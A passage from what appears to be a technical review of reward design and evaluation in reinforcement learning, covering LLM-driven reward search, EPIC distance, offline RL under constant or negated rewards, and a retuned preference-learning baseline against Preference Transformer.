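- The judge gives a continuous score, and gives it twice.
- The judge sees numerical data about the robot's state as well as the video.
- The search keeps its current best reward until another one beats it.

A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the shipped reward instead of the vision-language model's rating. The researchers did not tune it separately.

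The researchers ranked the methods with the Bradley-Terry model, treating each method as a player. On every task, they compared each search by one method with each search by another, and the higher task score won. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, ahead of REvolve. ERA-S's lead over REvolve and ERA-U's lead over RDA were both larger than the uncertainty. The top two places stayed the same when the researchers left out the four tasks used to develop ERA-U, and when they left out all seven tasks used at any stage of development.

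These checks make it unlikely that the recipe only suits the tasks it was developed on, but they do not remove the difference in tuning between the new methods and their rivals. The researchers adjusted ERA-U over 24 trials with this language model, and the final version used the same 40 trainings as the comparison. Nobody similarly adjusted REvolve or RF-Agent to the smaller budget. ERA-U has no access to the task score during a search, but its developers used task scores to choose among the 24 configurations. Part of its lead may therefore come from fitting the protocol, much as Eureka's rewards could fit a fixed learning algorithm.

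The development process also doesn't show which change mattered most. The configuration two before ERA-U led RDA by just 0.01. Compared with that configuration, ERA-U added the best-moment rule, ran trainings to completion instead of ending some early, and used the full number of trainings.

RDA and both ERA methods also start each new policy from the best one found so far, while the other methods start from scratch. By the fifth round, a policy may have had up to five million training steps instead of one million. This extra training, rather than better rewards, could explain some of their advantage over REvolve, though switching on this feature alone had no clear effect in the test of 30 choices. It cannot explain ERA-U's lead over RDA, since both methods start from the best earlier policy.

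A Bradley-Terry ranking counts wins and ignores their size, so a search that is always slightly better gets the same rating as one that is always far better. The results for individual tasks are also less one-sided than the ranking. Every method reached the maximum on one balancing task. Of the other 20 tasks, ERA-S had the highest average on nine and ERA-U on three, and they tied on one. Older methods were best on the remaining seven. The researchers present the two recipes as evidence that a small search over simple choices can achieve a lot, and they expect further search to produce something better.

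### Closeness to the shipped reward did not predict success

To test whether these searches succeed by rediscovering the shipped reward, the researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from it using EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021. Comparing raw reward values would be misleading, because two rewards can look different and still favour the same behaviour. For example, potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. This changes how quickly an agent learns but not which policy is best.

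EPIC first converts each reward into a standard form in which such additions cancel out:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are randomly drawn states and $A$ is a randomly drawn action. The second step is to calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and convert it into a distance:

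$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and potential shaping, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for exact opposites. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, and a distance of 0.45 to a correlation of about 0.6.

The researchers applied this measure to Eureka, RDA, CARD and a fourth method designed for the racing game Gran Turismo, with ten seeds each. They sampled 1,024 transitions per task from already competent policies. On Meta-World, the first three methods' rewards were about 0.2 from the shipped reward and the fourth's about 0.3, while random rewards were 0.65 away. On four MuJoCo tasks, the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

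The language model's rewards were quite similar to the human ones from the start. The similarity may simply reflect what the task requires, since any sensible reward for opening a drawer will depend on the handle and how far the drawer is open. Or the model may have memorized the rewards shipped with the benchmarks. The benchmarks are public, and the researchers acknowledge that information about the tasks may have leaked into the model's training data.

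Later rounds did not bring the rewards closer. Across 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten, even though the policies improved. Closeness also did not predict the task score. The rank correlation between the two was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, though it reached −0.4 and +0.4 on individual tasks.

The result does not show that any reward would work, because nearly all the rewards in this sample were close to the shipped one and differed only slightly from each other. EPIC also ignores potential shaping by design, and shaping can determine whether a modest learner makes progress within a million steps. The transitions come from competent policies, so the distance provides little information about how a reward scores the behavior of a policy early in training. The result is a good reason to evaluate rewards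 by training policies on them instead of relying on similarity to the shipped reward.

### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the researchers also rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each clip. They used five-point scales to judge whether the policy completed the task and whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. Their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark's own score on Meta-World, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but less well on MuJoCo (0.57), Assistax (0.36) and HumanoidBench (0.26).

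The HumanoidBench clips came from 67 learned policies for walking and crawling. Nine of these scored above 75% on the shipped reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the robots flailed while moving in the required direction. The researchers' hand-written hopping and rocking scripts scored about as highly, which suggests that reinforcement learning's tendency to find odd solutions doesn't fully explain the high scores.

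The scripts involved no learning, so the fault must be in the shipped rewards. The walking reward has no term for which way the robot faces or whether it alternates its legs, so hopping backwards satisfies it. The task score for walking has the same gap because it measures only forward speed. A method's lead on this suite is therefore evidence only that it makes a humanoid move forward, which need not involve walking.

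On Assistax, one policy for scratching an itch did well on the shipped reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that this is enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on the suite's second reward, which is meant to represent the patient's preferences.

Overall, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings (15%) had low naturalness ratings. Both raters co-wrote the paper, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.83. Their judgments of a slightly awkward arm movement therefore carry little weight. Their judgment of HumanoidBench is more reliable, because 70 of 73 naturalness ratings there were at the bottom of the scale and the raters were highly confident in all of them.

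The ratings also raise doubts about using a vision-language model as the judge. For policies with high task scores, the model's ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. The sample is small and the uncertainty large, but if the pattern is real, a search that relies on such a judge would get unreliable guidance once its policies become good.

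In the main humanoid result in Lee and colleagues' paper, RDA's success rate was slightly below Eureka's on four HumanoidBench tasks that involve handling objects. RDA did better on how well the behaviour matched the instructions, which GPT-4.1 rated at 0.70 for RDA, 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the shipped rewards. The videos give some support to these ratings, since Eureka's robot throws a package that it should push. RDA detected that its robot was pushing with its torso and changed the reward so that moving the package counted only while both hands were touching it. But only a model scored the results, and human ratings would make the comparison more convincing.

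### No score for the shipped reward

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* states in its introduction that rewards from methods like Eureka "typically far surpass human-written ones". BIRD does not test this claim. Its text and tables give no task score for a policy trained directly on a shipped reward. The researchers trained such policies on MuJoCo but used them only to collect transitions for the EPIC measurements.

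The published scores also don't show whether the shipped reward would have beaten the best method. On MuJoCo, they are scaled only against a random policy (0) and the best method's average (1). The claim still rests on the earlier papers, which support a weaker one. CARD mostly matched the expert-written rewards, and Eureka and REvolve did worse than the shipped ones when a smaller model wrote the code. Most of the larger gains were over rewards that nobody had tuned for the comparison.

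The evidence is also narrow. All 21 tasks are in simulated robotics, and the researchers did not vary the language model that writes the rewards. A different model could change both the ranking of methods and how well their rewards compare with a person's.

Adding the missing baseline would have taken very little compute. The main comparison involved about 1,500 searches and more than 50,000 policy trainings, and training on the shipped reward with the same number of seeds would have added 180 trainings. A search over the shipped reward's weights, with 40 trainings per seed, would have been a stronger baseline and would have taken about as much compute as one more method.

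## Offline datasets on which a constant reward is enough

The agents in *Eureka* and BIRD learn by acting, so they would usually learn a useless policy from an uninformative reward. Offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded behaviour. If that behaviour is competent, an algorithm that stays close to it can do well under almost any reward. A learned reward may then match a hand-designed one only because neither has much influence on the policy. Testing control rewards, such as a constant, can reveal this.

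### Training on zeros

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran such a test on 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings from simulated robots, mazes and traffic. They wanted to find datasets suitable for testing their own preference-learning method. On each dataset, they trained policies with the original reward, a reward of zero on every step, and a constant reward equal to the dataset's average. They mainly used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), with three seeds.

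They expressed the loss from removing the shipped reward as a degradation percentage:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\left(\text{GT} - \max(\text{Avg}, \text{Zero}, \text{Random}),\; 0\right)}{\text{GT} - \min(\text{Avg}, \text{Zero}, \text{Random})} \times 100\%.$$

GT ("ground truth") is the score of policies trained on the reward included with the dataset. Avg and Zero are the scores of policies trained on the constant reward and the zero reward. Random is the same for all datasets from one environment, so it is apparently the score of a policy that acts at random rather than one trained on random rewards.

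In Maze2D-umaze, a ball has to reach a fixed point in a small maze. The shipped reward led to a score of 104.4, the best alternative to 56.5 and the worst alternative to 49.5. The shipped reward's lead was 47.9 over the best alternative and 54.9 over the worst, and dividing the first by the second gives a degradation of about 87%. Hopper-medium contains recordings of a one-legged robot controlled by a partly trained policy. There the constant reward led to a higher score than the shipped reward (1192.8 versus 1152.1), so the degradation is 0%.

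Six of the 17 datasets had 0% degradation, and four more had less than 5%. Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept only five datasets: two mazes, a traffic-merging task, a kitchen task, and HalfCheetah-random, which records a simulated runner making random movements.

Two of these five are doubtful. HalfCheetah-random is right at the threshold, with a degradation of 19.98% when calculated from the published scores. The kitchen task has a published score of 0.3 with both the shipped and the zero reward, so its reported degradation of 25% depends on a difference lost in rounding. Another kitchen dataset has a reported degradation of 16.7%, but it should be 0% because the constant reward did better than the shipped one.

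The formula also affects how suitable a dataset looks. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), divided the same loss by the absolute value of GT. This gave HalfCheetah-random a degradation of 539%, because its GT was only 11.0. The 2023 formula avoids that problem but can exaggerate small differences. If the shipped reward scored 100 and all three alternatives scored 99, the degradation would be 100%, although the reward would hardly matter. Readers should look at the scores as well as the percentage.

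### The same recordings with another algorithm

AWR's insensitivity to the reward follows from how it trains a policy $\pi$ on a dataset $D$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{\mathcal{R}_{s,a} - V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The policy imitates the recorded actions, giving some more weight than others. $\mathcal{R}_{s,a}$ is the return that followed action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the difference between them affects the weight. With $\beta = 1$, an action that led to a return 2 above average gets a weight of about 7.4. If every reward is zero, every weight is $\exp(0) = 1$ and AWR becomes plain imitation, also called behavioural cloning. A constant reward has the same effect if all episodes are equally long, but if some end early, their length can indicate how well they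 went.

Plain imitation of an expert gives an expert policy, which explains the good results on expert data. Other algorithms use rewards differently, so Shin and colleagues repeated the test with three of them, including BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and CQL, which lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Shipped reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
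|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-expert | AWR | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| HalfCheetah-expert | BEAR | 11,329 | 11,269 | 10,628 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | AWR | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | CQL | 5,603 | 1,145 | −512 |
| Maze2D-medium | AWR | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Maze2D-medium | BEAR | 18.6 | 29.8 | 22.5 |

AWR's scores on HalfCheetah-expert are weak evidence that the reward is unnecessary. BEAR scored more than twenty times as high on the same data, so AWR evidently failed to learn from it under any reward. BEAR's results are more convincing because its policies ran well and scored only slightly lower when the reward was constant.

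HalfCheetah-medium-replay would be a poor test of a learned reward with AWR but a good one with CQL. The medium maze separates rewards well with AWR, but with BEAR every reward leads to a score below 44.8, the average for random actions. A dataset's suitability therefore depends on the algorithm, and researchers who change the algorithm need to rerun the control rewards.

### Good policies from negated rewards

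Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that many policies trained on deliberately wrong rewards did much better than the recordings they learned from, which imitation can't explain. The wrong rewards were zero, random values between 0 and 1, and the dataset's original reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, and reported results over ten seeds.

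The table gives their results for ATAC, an algorithm designed to be cautious about actions the data does not cover. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Dataset | Plain imitation | Shipped reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d-expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
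| Hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper-medium, agents trained on each of the three wrong rewards beat both imitation and agents trained on the shipped reward. Hopper's shipped reward gives 1 for every step the robot stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An ordinary online agent trained on the negated reward would do best by falling over at once or hopping backwards. The offline agents stayed up for an average of 998 of the 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recordings.

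Li and colleagues changed the data in a way that partly explains this. For the wrong rewards, they removed the transitions in which the robot falls. They also trained on the dataset's original reward with the same transitions removed. ATAC then scored 88.1 on Hopper-medium, still below its scores with the wrong rewards, so the removal does not fully account for the result.

Removing the falls from the data matters much more for CQL. On Walker2d-medium, CQL scores 81.4 with the shipped reward on the full dataset, but only 2.1 with the same reward once the falls are removed. Replacing the reward with zeros as well gives 2.0. The drop from 81.4 to 2.0 therefore comes from the change to the data and gives no evidence that CQL needs a correct reward on this dataset.

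The tuning also helped the wrong rewards somewhat. For every dataset and reward, the researchers tried up to four settings for how conservative the algorithm was and chose among them by the true score, which someone with only a wrong reward could not do. The only algorithm they did not tune, the Decision Transformer, scored between 62.4 and 63.5 on Hopper-medium with all four rewards. So the reward can be irrelevant even without tuning, though some of the highest scores may require tuning.

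### How caution replaces the reward

Offline algorithms can't try an action to find out what happens, so if they overestimate an action that is missing from the data, nothing corrects the mistake. Many algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning that they treat unfamiliar actions as if they lead to bad results. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to stay within the recorded behaviour a "survival instinct".

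One example is a grid world with a key and some lava, where reaching the key gives a reward of 1 and touching lava gives −1. The recorded agents often behave badly. However, an episode stops as soon as the agent touches lava and otherwise runs to the time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there until then, so the longest recordings are the successful ones.

The researchers replaced the rewards with zero, random or negated values and trained a policy with PEVI, a simple pessimistic algorithm. It works as follows:

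1. PEVI starts by assuming the lowest possible value for everything that the data does not cover, including whatever might have followed a recording that stopped early.
2. It subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the value of each action, where $n$ is how often that action occurs in the data. An action recorded once gets ten times the penalty of an action recorded 100 times.
3. It works backwards from the end of the episode and chooses the actions with the highest remaining value. Paths into lava soon leave the data and get a very low value, whereas the path to the key stays inside it.

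All three wrong rewards produced the same policy, which reached the key. Plain imitation failed because it copied the common actions regardless of where they led.

More generally, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even if nobody wrote the constraint into it:

$$\max_\pi \; V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c}(d_0) \le 0.$$

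$V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0)$ is the expected return under the wrong reward $\tilde r$ from the starting states $d_0$. The cost $c$ is 1 whenever the policy takes an action in a situation that the data does not cover, and 0 otherwise, so the constraint requires the policy to stay within the data. Optimizing $\tilde r$ can only select among policies that meet this constraint, so it does little harm if all of them are good.

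Their main theorem, stated informally, is that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then comes close to the best policy $\pi^*$ under the true reward $r$:

$$V_r^{\pi^*}(d_0) - V_r^{\hat\pi}(d_0) \le O(\iota).$$

The error $\iota$ shrinks towards zero as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows. Apart from some technical assumptions, the theorem has three conditions:

- The data covers the situations and actions that the best policy would encounter.
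- The algorithm is sufficiently pessimistic.
- The data has a "positive bias", meaning that any policy that nearly solves the constrained problem with one of the wrong rewards also does well under the true reward.

The theorem depends heavily on the last condition, which nearly assumes that staying within the data is enough. Its contribution is to show that pessimistic algorithms stay within the data over whole episodes, which imitation does not guarantee. The theorem does not establish whether a particular dataset has a positive bias, so researchers still have to test for it.

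The D4RL results fit this explanation. In most Hopper and Walker2d datasets, episodes end when the robot falls, so longer episodes tend to have higher returns. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, and training with wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation there. The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d mix the behaviour of many policies, so an agent can stay within the data in several ways, some much worse than others.

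On Meta-World, Li and colleagues created the bias when they recorded the data, by ending episodes when the arm succeeded and letting failed attempts run to the time limit. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the shipped reward and 83–92% with the wrong ones, compared with 58% for imitation. They note that the original environment does not mark success in this way and that its data generally lacks the bias. Two datasets from the same robot task can therefore differ in how well they test a reward.

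### A learned reward needs to beat the control

When a dataset has a strong positive bias, a high score is no evidence that a method learned a reward. Papers usually compare that score with the one obtained using the dataset's own reward, but this can't show whether the learned reward mattered, because the dataset's reward may be just as irrelevant. Training with a control reward, such as a constant, gives the baseline needed to tell.

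Shin and colleagues report figures for comparing learned rewards with zero and constant rewards. They learned rewards from synthetic preferences on nearly all their datasets, including the ones they considered unsuitable, and trained policies with AWR. Their table scales all the results so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the dataset's own reward scores 100. The learned rewards in the table come from the query method they recommend, which selects pairs of clips on which several reward networks disagree.

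| Dataset | Better of zero and constant reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 13 | 93.5 |
| Maze2D-medium | −11 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 80 | 113.7 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 97 | 103.0 |
| Hopper-medium | 104 | 93.6 |

The mazes provide by far the best evidence that the method learned something. If we ignored the middle column, the learned reward would seem to do best on the HalfCheetah datasets and somewhat worse in the mazes. But a constant reward already scores 97 on HalfCheetah-medium, and with three seeds the learned reward's 6-point lead there could be chance. On Hopper-medium, the learned reward trained worse policies than a constant did.

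How researchers summarise several controls depends on what they want to know. Li and colleagues propose estimating a dataset's positive bias as

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\left(\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}),\; 0\right)},$$

where $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible score and the other terms are the scores with the three wrong rewards. If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for Hopper-medium and 1.9 for Hopper-medium-replay. This measure uses the worst of the three controls, because the researchers ask whether a good policy is guaranteed whatever the reward. To test reward learning, the best control is the more relevant one. If zero rewards already produce an excellent policy, the dataset is a poor test, however badly negated rewards do.

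A high control score means that researchers can't use the dataset to tell a reward learning method from no method, but it doesn't show that the method is bad. Someone who has good recordings and needs a working policy may even benefit, because they can take less care over the reward.

### Data that leaves room for the reward

Offline data can still be a fair test of reward learning if it contains many kinds of behaviour. In D4RL's maze datasets, the ball travels between randomly chosen points, so imitating the data does not take it to any particular destination, and only the reward specifies where it should go. Shin and colleagues conclude that random recordings and recordings of many tasks are the most suitable for such tests.

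However, a constant reward can be enough even when the data comes from random behaviour. On Hopper-random, AWR scored higher with a constant reward than with the reward shipped with the dataset. Li and colleagues found a larger difference with ATAC, which scored 5.6 with the shipped reward and between 18.4 and 30.5 with the wrong ones. An episode lasts longer when the randomly moving robot happens to stay upright, so the data is still biased toward good behaviour.

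A weak algorithm can also hide the value of a reward. On Hopper-medium-replay, ATAC scored 101.5 with the shipped reward, 24 points above its best control, so the recordings contained enough variety for the reward to matter. AWR did slightly better on the same dataset with a constant than with the shipped reward, and that result alone would suggest that the dataset is useless for testing rewards.

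Shin and colleagues also built new tasks in which the desired behaviour is rare in the data or absent. In one, the ball has to reach its goal in the medium maze while avoiding a forbidden region. After 25 queries, the learned policy took a longer route around the region. In an open maze, they used recordings of trips between random points to teach several patterns, including clockwise and anticlockwise circuits, a "Z" shape, and staying near the top. No recording contained a complete circuit. One of the researchers supplied the preferences for the anticlockwise circuit, and six participants in a user study later taught nearly the same behaviour.

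For a third group of tasks, the researchers recorded 1,000 episodes of random movement by a cart with a pole attached. They then trained policies to balance the pole or to spin it in a chosen direction while keeping the cart in view.

| Behaviour | Steps out of 200 in the recordings | Steps out of 200 with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
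| Spinning anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

The two spinning tasks act as a control for each other because they use the same recordings but require opposite behaviour. A policy that did not depend on the reward could not do well on both. Researchers can do the same with any dataset for which they can define two conflicting goals.

These tasks show that the learned reward matters, but not that it is better than a hand-designed one. Shin and colleagues report no policies trained on a hand-designed reward for the spinning tasks, although it would be easy to write one that uses the pole's speed in the chosen direction, minus a penalty when the cart leaves the visible track. The user study does include such a comparison for the medium maze. A reward learned from the participants' pooled answers led to a score of 122.6, slightly below the 134.6 for the shipped reward. Both are far above the 34.5 that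 AWR reached with zero rewards, so the participants clearly conveyed the goal through their preferences.

### What later preference papers use

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) report in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that by 2024 most papers on offline preference learning had tested their methods on D4RL. They cite the results with wrong rewards as a reason to stop relying on D4RL. Their own method, LiRE, builds a ranked list of clips by comparing each new clip with several earlier ones. To test it, they created new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite. They found that existing methods failed to learn many of the tasks in these datasets, even with a large number of preferences. Such failures are a good sign in a benchmark because they show that the recordings alone don't guarantee success.

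Later papers differ in their choice of datasets. Rajaram and colleagues' 2025 experiments include hopping and kitchen datasets of the kind found in D4RL, so the recordings may explain part of their method's tolerance of reversed labels. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, avoid D4RL's locomotion data and give the survival instinct as their reason. Their method first learns a general description of how the environment behaves and then uses preferences to find the right policy. They test it mainly on 16 Control Suite tasks, using recordings that an exploration program made without any task reward. Because the recorded behaviour is not directed at the tasks, which include walking, standing, running and flipping, copying it is unlikely to succeed.

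With 2,000 synthetic preferences, the full method scored 962 on Walker-walk, while five earlier preference methods scored between 199 and 220. Their scores were similarly close on the other three Walker tasks. These five methods may have learned roughly the same imperfect reward, or their rewards may have hardly affected the policies. A control run with zero rewards would distinguish these explanations, but the main experiments do not include one.

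Yang and colleagues ran a related check on their own method by setting the weight of the preference loss to zero during fine-tuning on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk. The method did worse than with any of the positive weights they tried, which is good evidence that the preferences contribute to its success on those two tasks. They report no such check for the robot-arm task with human labels, which uses a dataset from Choi and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' method succeeded 71.2% of the time on that task and LiRE 70.0%, but without a control nobody can tell how much of either figure comes from the human preferences.

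## A simple reward network that was undertuned

Reward networks, like hand-designed rewards, can be undertuned when they serve as baselines. Papers on preference learning often compare a new reward network with an older, simpler one, and the same researchers usually train both. In 2023, a network that takes history into account seemed to beat a plain network by a wide margin on recorded robot data. Later that year, another team retrained the plain network more carefully, and the margin disappeared.

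### Why history might matter

The Bradley-Terry model adds up the rewards in a clip, and a plain network computes each of them from a single step. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced this sum with a weighted one:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t + \exp \sum_t w^2_t\, \hat r^2_t}.$$

Here the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. A transformer computes both. The ordinary model is the special case where every weight is 1 and $\hat r_t$ depends only on step $t$.

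People watch a clip from beginning to end, so an early stumble can affect how they judge the rest. They also give extra weight to remarkable moments. Some goals can't be expressed one step at a time. Halfway through the second turn of a double backflip, a robot may have the same posture and speed as halfway through the first, so a plain reward network has to give both moments the same reward. Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to teach Hopper to do double backflips, which an agent with a plain reward network did not learn.

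The argument is weaker for the benchmark tasks that supply most of the paper's evidence. Hopper's score is a sum of single-step rewards, so a plain network can express it. The policy sees only the current state and trains on $\hat r_t$ without the weights. In these tasks, history can help mainly by improving the fit to the human labels.

### The reported advantage

Kim and colleagues tested both networks on 12 offline datasets. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must get through a maze. Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d must move forward, and a robot arm must lift a cube (Lift) or put a can in a bin (Can). The researchers provided 100 to 1,000 preference labels per dataset themselves. They trained the policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that estimates values only from recorded actions, and ran each experiment eight times. They also repeated the tests with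 synthetic labels.

| Tasks (four datasets each) | Plain, human labels | Transformer, human labels | Plain, synthetic labels | Transformer, synthetic labels | Shipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.2 | 49.4 | 26.3 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 62.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Lift and Can | 72.8 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

On the walking tasks, the transformer nearly matched the built-in reward when trained on human labels, while the plain network fell far behind. The two networks performed equally well on those tasks with synthetic labels. Kim and colleagues concluded that synthetic labels can be misleading because people take context into account and the program that generates the labels does not.

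But most of the gap on the walking tasks comes from one dataset, hopper-medium-replay, which contains everything a policy did while it trained to a medium level of performance. The plain network scored 62.77 there with synthetic labels and only 11.56 with human ones. Either people judged Hopper in a way no single-step reward can capture, or the plain network did not train properly.

### The same network with more care

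Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, tested the second possibility, although this was not their main aim. Their method uses no reward network and fits the preferences directly to the agent's value estimates. For a fair comparison, they wrote their own version of the plain network and trained it on Kim and colleagues' human labels.

The new version had the same size and learning rate as the old one. Hejna and Sadigh attribute its better results to careful tuning and data augmentation. They found that the number of training steps matters a great deal, because the network easily underfits one Walker2d dataset and overfits the other. For the augmentation, they trained on a random 64-step section of each 100-step clip and kept the label. With 37 possible starting points, each labelled pair provides 37 overlapping examples. The augmentation made a large difference on Hopper.

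The table shows scores on D4RL's scale for Hopper and Walker2d, and success rates in percent for Lift and Can. The medium-expert datasets mix recordings of a partly trained policy with recordings of an expert.

| Dataset | Plain network, as first reported | Preference Transformer | Plain network, retuned | Shipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.6 | 84.5 | 70.2 | 83.1 |
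| Hopper, medium-expert | 57.8 | 69.0 | 103.0 | 73.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 72.1 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 73.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.3 | 110.1 | 109.1 | 107.8 |
| Lift, one skilled operator | 84.8 | 91.8 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| Lift, six operators | 91.0 | 86.8 | 90.0 | 86.8 |
| Can, one skilled operator | 68.0 | 69.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 |
| Can, six operators | 47.5 | 50.5 | 53.6 | 56.3 |
| **Average** | **67.6** | **79.2** | **83.7** | **81.5** |

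The transformer's 11.6-point lead over the plain network becomes a 4.6-point deficit (calculated before rounding). The plain network rose from 11.56 to 70.20 on hopper-medium-replay and from 57.75 to 103.0 on hopper-medium-expert, and these two datasets account for about 80% of its total improvement. Since the labels were the same, they cannot have caused the plain network's earlier low scores on Hopper.

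### How far the reversal can be trusted

The plain network's average rose by 16.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so the first version was clearly weak. There is much less evidence that the retuned network is better than the transformer. Its lead of 4.6 points has a standard error of about 2.7, and it shrinks to 0.3 without hopper-medium-expert. Hejna and Sadigh ran only five seeds, and their results on hopper-medium-replay had a standard deviation of 35.

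The transformer's original lead was almost five standard errors, which easily passed the same kind of test. Running more seeds would not have revealed the problem, because repeated runs measure random variation, and the problem was that the simple network was undertuned.

The second comparison is also uneven, this time in the plain network's favour. Hejna and Sadigh copied the transformer's scores from Kim and colleagues instead of retraining it, and Kim and colleagues mention that more layers and longer training can improve it. Hejna and Sadigh also say that the transformer cannot use the augmentation, because cutting a clip removes part of the history that its reward depends on. This could count as a real advantage of the simpler network or as an extra unrelated to whether using history helps.

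The baseline result is more credible because the retuned network outscored Hejna and Sadigh's own method, which averaged 79.2. They were promoting a rival to transformers, so they had a reason to show that transformers are unnecessary, but no reason to make the plain network look good.

They did not rerun AntMaze, where the transformer's lead had been largest. Neither paper reports a control such as a constant reward, which can be enough to do well on some Hopper and Walker2d recordings.

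### Independent re-implementations

In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) retrained both networks on Kim and colleagues' human labels for the four Hopper and Walker2d datasets, with five seeds each. Their transformer had three attention layers instead of one and was trained for ten times as many steps. With IQL, the plain network averaged 77.7 and the transformer 80.6, a difference well within the uncertainty. With AWAC, the transformer led by 79.1 to 64.2 on the same four datasets, but on four Meta-World tasks with synthetic labels, the plain network succeeded 55% of the time and the transformer 35%.

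Gao and colleagues also found a possible reason why Hopper is so sensitive to implementation. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so the labels do not determine whether the learned rewards are positive or negative. The sign matters when an episode ends as soon as the robot falls. Suppose a network gives 1 per step for good hopping and 0.5 for poor hopping. Subtracting 2 from both fits the labels equally well, but hopping well for 1,000 steps now earns −1,000, while hopping poorly and falling after 10 steps earns −15, so the robot gets a higher total reward by falling early.

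To prevent this, Gao and colleagues ended both networks with an operation that replaces negative outputs with zero on these tasks. Without it, performance fell severely on some of the tasks. A similar detail may have contributed to the original score of 11.56, though nobody has tested that explanation.

The largest comparison is in *Uni-RLHF*, for which Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected new labels from about 100 paid workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. The researchers trained both types of network on 24 D4RL datasets with three offline algorithms and three seeds. The table shows the averages with the workers' labels. The Adroit tasks involve a robot hand that turns a pen, opens a door or uses a hammer.

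| Algorithm | Network | Walking and running (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6) | Adroit (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Plain | 73.3 | 55.9 | 49.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 69.1 | 56.1 | 54.1 |
| CQL | Plain | 50.1 | 37.1 | 40.2 |
| CQL | Transformer | 55.7 | 50.1 | 42.2 |
| TD3BC | Plain | 51.9 | 23.8 | 1.8 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 71.8 | 25.4 | 5.6 |

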